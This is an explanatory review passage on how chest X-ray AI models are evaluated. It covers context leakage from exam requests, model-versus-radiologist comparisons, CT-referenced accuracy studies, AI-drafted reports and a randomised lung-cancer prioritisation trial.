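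On the standard fourteen MIMIC-CXR labels, CaMCheX had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.806 for the best earlier model in the paper. The earlier model also read the reason for the examination, and its images were 224 pixels wide instead of 1,024, so the difference in AUROC doesn't measure what the text adds.

The gain from the text is hard to interpret because the reason for the exam and the labels come from the same report. As in Shahid and Iqbal's experiment, the reason may predict a label because it reflects disease or because it influenced the radiologist. It may also name a condition the doctors already know about, such as an effusion they are monitoring.

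The gain is most useful when a program sorts a queue of unread X-rays on its own. Even then, a request such as "known pneumothorax, check drain" could move a patient already receiving treatment ahead of one with an unsuspected pneumothorax.

For the doctor who wrote the request, the relevant comparison is between the reason alone and the reason with the X-rays. Adding the X-rays raises the score from 0.745 to 0.903, a large gain, so CaMCheX does much more than repeat the request. Adding the text to the X-rays raises the score from 0.859 to 0.903, but this doctor already has the information in the text. A doctor who treated the combined score as independent evidence would count the history twice.

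Vital signs are less open to this objection, because emergency staff measure them separately from the radiologist's report. Adding them raised the AUROC by only 0.013. Some of that gain could come from the model detecting whether the patient was in the emergency department, since CaMCheX receives a placeholder when there are no emergency measurements.

Sloan and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.904 on a small hand-labelled test set, so mistakes by the labelling software probably don't explain the high scores. But if the annotators worked from the reports, the radiologist's knowledge of the patient's history still influenced the labels. Testing CaMCheX against labels made from the images alone would remove that influence. Giving the model the same X-rays with another patient's reason for the examination would show how much a wrong reason can change its answer.

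## Comparisons with radiologists and studies in clinical use

A hospital considering buying a chest X-ray model wants to know whether the model will help its doctors diagnose patients better. The most direct evidence would come from a trial that follows patients whose doctors know their histories and are given or denied the model's output at random. Such trials are rare. Most of the evidence comes from studies that compare models with radiologists on stored images, or that compare radiologists' readings of stored images with and without a model's help.

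Results for the hypothetical model that detects only a patient's risk group would depend heavily on the study design. If the model and a radiologist both see only the image, the model might outperform the radiologist on a finding that is hard to see. Radiologists working without the patient's notes may well improve when they see the model's output, because it gives them some of the history that the researchers withheld. A trial in ordinary care would find no benefit, because doctors there already have the notes.

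Trials have a different weakness. A model that detects disease well can still make no difference if the hospital can't act on its results.

### Models and radiologists on the same X-rays

Each of the eight open-weight systems in the image-swap audit was significantly less accurate than either of two board-certified radiologists who read the same images. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave the radiologists 200 MIMIC-CXR films and the same yes-or-no questions the systems had answered. Half of the films showed the finding in question. The radiologists were right 86% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% to 73% for the systems.

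| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 8 years' experience | 86% | 86% |
| Radiologist, 10 years' experience | 90% | 74% |
| The four systems that used the image | 73–95% | 51–60% |

Most of the gap comes from false positives. The systems that used the image detected roughly as many of the findings as the radiologists did, but they also output "yes" for 40% to 49% of films without the finding.

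Another set contained 80 films that all showed the finding, so false alarms were impossible. Three radiologists scored between 59% and 81% on this set, a text-only control scored 84%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%.

The radiologists had no patient history, which made the comparison even but took away information they would have at work. The team did not match the films with and without a finding for drains or other devices, so a system could have scored higher by relying on those devices. The films without a finding had labels taken from reports, so a few of the false alarms may have been real findings that the original radiologist didn't mention. Those would count against the two radiologists as well, and they can't easily explain why the systems raised so many more false alarms.

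### Frontier general models

Stronger models than these eight exist, but there is little good evidence on how they perform on ordinary chest X-rays. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), published by the developer of a competing radiology model, tests general models on 16 sheets in the format of a British qualifying exam for radiologists. Each sheet has 25 X-rays, just over half of them of the chest. GPT-5.4 averaged 44.6 points out of 125 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 23.6, and neither passed a sheet. The developer estimated the pass marks itself, and its own radiologists spot-checked them. All the X-rays are abnormal, so the test can't measure how often a model raises a false alarm on a healthy patient.

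Other tests show fast improvement. CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India, runs a benchmark of difficult radiology cases called Radiology's Last Exam, which is not limited to chest X-rays. In the lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the model's accuracy was 51%, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for board-certified radiologists.

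The second version of the benchmark has 200 cases and also asks models how confident they are. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, so much of the remaining gap was in recognising when not to answer.

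Newer versions of both models have come out since, so the gap may already be smaller. The benchmark still can't show how useful the models would be in a hospital, because its cases are much harder than those in a normal day's work, and its scores don't show what a model relied on.

### Tests on hospital patients

CT scans show the chest in far more detail than X-rays, so researchers can use them to check an AI tool's findings without relying on anyone's reading of the X-ray. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, did this for two commercial tools at a university hospital in Ankara, using 1,707 X-rays from 1,680 patients. The CT scan had to be taken within 14 days of the X-ray, or within two days for conditions that change quickly, such as effusion.

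The scans showed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could find only 55% of them on the matching X-rays. They could find only 25% of the lung nodules, mostly because the others were tiny. The team calculated sensitivity from the visible abnormalities alone. This is a fair test of X-ray reading, but a tool with perfect sensitivity by this measure could still have missed three quarters of the nodules.

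One tool was more sensitive to fractures, nodules and effusions, and the other was more specific. Each tool ran at its manufacturer's default operating point, so the difference may partly reflect the companies' choice of threshold. The comparison may also understate both tools' sensitivity, because the radiologists had already seen each abnormality on the CT when they looked for it on the X-ray, which makes it easier to spot.

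The tools received no clinical information. But everyone in the study had a CT scan shortly before or after the X-ray, which suggests that their doctors often had a reason to investigate further. The team analysed standard and bedside films separately, which addresses one confounder. The planned analyses did not separate patients with drains or known diagnoses from the rest.

An AI system can help a doctor if the two make different mistakes. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared a commercial system with one emergency physician on X-rays of 920 emergency patients who had a CT scan within four hours. Some of their errors differed, and combining their findings raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. If a finding counts whenever either reader reports it, sensitivity can't fall and specificity can't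 rise, however accurate the second reader is. Even a program that flagged patients at random would catch some cases the physician missed. A better measure of the system's usefulness is how many extra cases it finds for each extra false alarm.

A hospital in Taiwan ran a rib-fracture detector silently on 23,251 emergency X-rays. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* reports a sensitivity of 74.5% and a specificity of 93.3%. Because only about 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture, three out of four alarms were false.

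The detector could still be useful. It took about 10 seconds per X-ray, while the radiologist's report took a median of 3.3 hours. A doctor who gets an alarm can look at the ribs again while the patient is still there. But doctors never saw the output, so the study couldn't measure whether it helped them. The study's reference standard was the radiologist's report, and a radiologist who knows about a fall may examine the ribs more carefully.

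### Readers with and without a model

Agarwal and colleagues came closest to measuring what a model adds to a doctor's knowledge, because they varied the patient's history and the model's output separately. Their 227 radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with the classifier's predictions, some with the patient's history and some with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's reason for the examination. The team scored the readings against the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

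The radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's history. Seeing the classifier's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the classifier alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions improved accuracy when the classifier was very confident and reduced it when the classifier was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident ones less accurate.

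The radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence, described earlier, were therefore a bigger obstacle than the classifier's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases would be better left to the radiologist alone or the classifier alone than to a radiologist assisted by the classifier. The classifier dates from 2019, and a better one might help more, but it would not by itself correct the radiologists' mistakes.

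Assistance can work better on a single, well-defined task. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* tested readers at six levels of experience, from junior radiographers to board-certified radiologists, and concluded that a program's help made them more accurate and that this benefit was robust to confounding artefacts. That is encouraging for a hospital, but the program itself may still respond to drains, because a reader who sees that a drain triggered an alarm can dismiss it.

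In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) used an online simulation to test whether alerts helped emergency physicians recognise a pneumothorax they had first missed. This is a good measure of added value because it excludes alerts for pneumothoraces the physicians had already found. The alerts also changed which patients the physicians sent for CT without reducing the number of scans, but a simulation can't show whether the redirected scans would have helped patients.

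AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest imaging in which better explanations made readers more likely to accept a language model's suggestions, whether right or wrong. More expert readers were less susceptible to the wrong ones. A model that relies on a shortcut could therefore mislead readers more easily if it also writes a convincing explanation.

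### Draft reports

Some newer systems write a draft report for a radiologist to correct. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) evaluated MAIRA-X, which Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed and trained on Mayo Clinic data. Nine radiologists reviewed original and AI-generated reports on 600 past studies without knowing which was which. Three of them checked each report against the images.

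| Reports with | Original | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| A critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| A critical error confirmed by senior radiologists | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| An omitted finding or device | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| An error in a sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |

This is a strong result for a program that writes whole reports, and most of its drafts would have needed no correction. Sharma and colleagues call the rates of critical error comparable, although the difference between 3.0% and 4.6% is statistically significant. The difference looked larger after the three most senior radiologists re-examined every case with a suspected critical error, because they confirmed such errors about two and a half times as often in the AI-generated reports.

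The reviewers often disagreed with one another. Only one of the three had flagged more than 80% of the sentences with errors or omissions.

MAIRA-X receives the previous X-ray, the full previous report and the reason for the examination along with the new images. For a patient whose condition hasn't changed, a program could write a mostly correct report by repeating the last one. The evaluation had no text-only control to show how often that would work. The same radiologists could easily provide one by reviewing drafts written without the new X-ray.

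MAIRA-X is meant to describe treatment devices, so the test included many patients who had them. In one half of the test, 79% of the patients had no tubes or lines, and in the other half everyone had at least one. Both the radiologists and MAIRA-X made more errors with the second group. This suggests that X-rays showing tubes or lines are harder to report, but the comparison doesn't test whether MAIRA-X treats a drain as evidence of a pneumothorax. The developers ran the study themselves, on patients from the hospital system that supplied the training data, and nobody used the drafts in treating patients.

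Radiologists at three Chinese hospitals used AI-drafted reports in practice. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Janus-Pro-CXR, which they had trained partly on MIMIC-CXR. For each of 296 patients, one junior radiologist edited the program's draft and another wrote a report from scratch. A senior radiologist then produced the final version.

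Experts gave the assisted reports an average quality score of 4.36 and the unassisted reports 4.12. The assisted radiologists took 121 seconds per report instead of 148, or 18% less time. The published confidence interval for the difference in quality, 0.216 to 0.283, is about as narrow as it would be if the two radiologists' scores were perfectly correlated. The team may have treated several experts' ratings of one report as ratings of separate patients. But the difference would be significant even if the scores were uncorrelated, so the main result probably holds.

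The time saved is a benefit even if the program relies partly on context. A radiologist has to mention the pacemaker and old surgical wires anyway, and a draft that lists them saves typing. But quality scores and reading times don't show whether the junior radiologists found any disease they would otherwise have missed. The comparison also assumes that the radiologists in the two groups were equally skilled.

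### A randomised trial in lung cancer

The largest trial tested whether software could speed up lung cancer diagnosis. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts. A commercial program, qXR, analysed every X-ray. On days chosen at random, it also alerted staff to abnormal X-rays so they could report those first.

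| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Prioritisation shortened the wait for a report by 13 hours but had no significant effect on anything that followed, probably because patients still had to wait for scans and appointments. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers read the X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

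The trial assigned days at random, so differences in medical history or treatment devices are unlikely to explain the result. But it provides little evidence about qXR's diagnostic accuracy, because it compared two ways of using qXR and had no group without it. The radiologists and radiographers who wrote the reports could see qXR's marks on every X-ray in both groups.

The trial's reviews of disagreements are more informative about what qXR might add. Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that qXR marked as abnormal but that was reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when the X-ray was abnormal according to both qXR and the report. Some of these 53 patients might have been diagnosed earlier if someone had followed up on qXR's result.

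An X-ray counted as abnormal if qXR marked any of 29 kinds of finding, including an enlarged heart, so it would be wrong to count all 53 as cancers that the program found and the doctors missed. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the person writing the report had definitely made a mistake.

Following up every mark would also create a lot of work. The program and the report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays. Specialists reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 81% of those they reviewed. The other 4,994 had findings that needed action. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives this number as 6,750, which includes the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

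A program may help more where no radiologist is available. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* is the protocol for LuAna, a trial that will compare general practitioners' readings with and without a program's help. The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of participants switch from usual practice to the program at different times. The main outcome is agreement with a panel of radiologists, so the trial can show whether the doctors read X-rays more accurately, but not whether their patients recover sooner.
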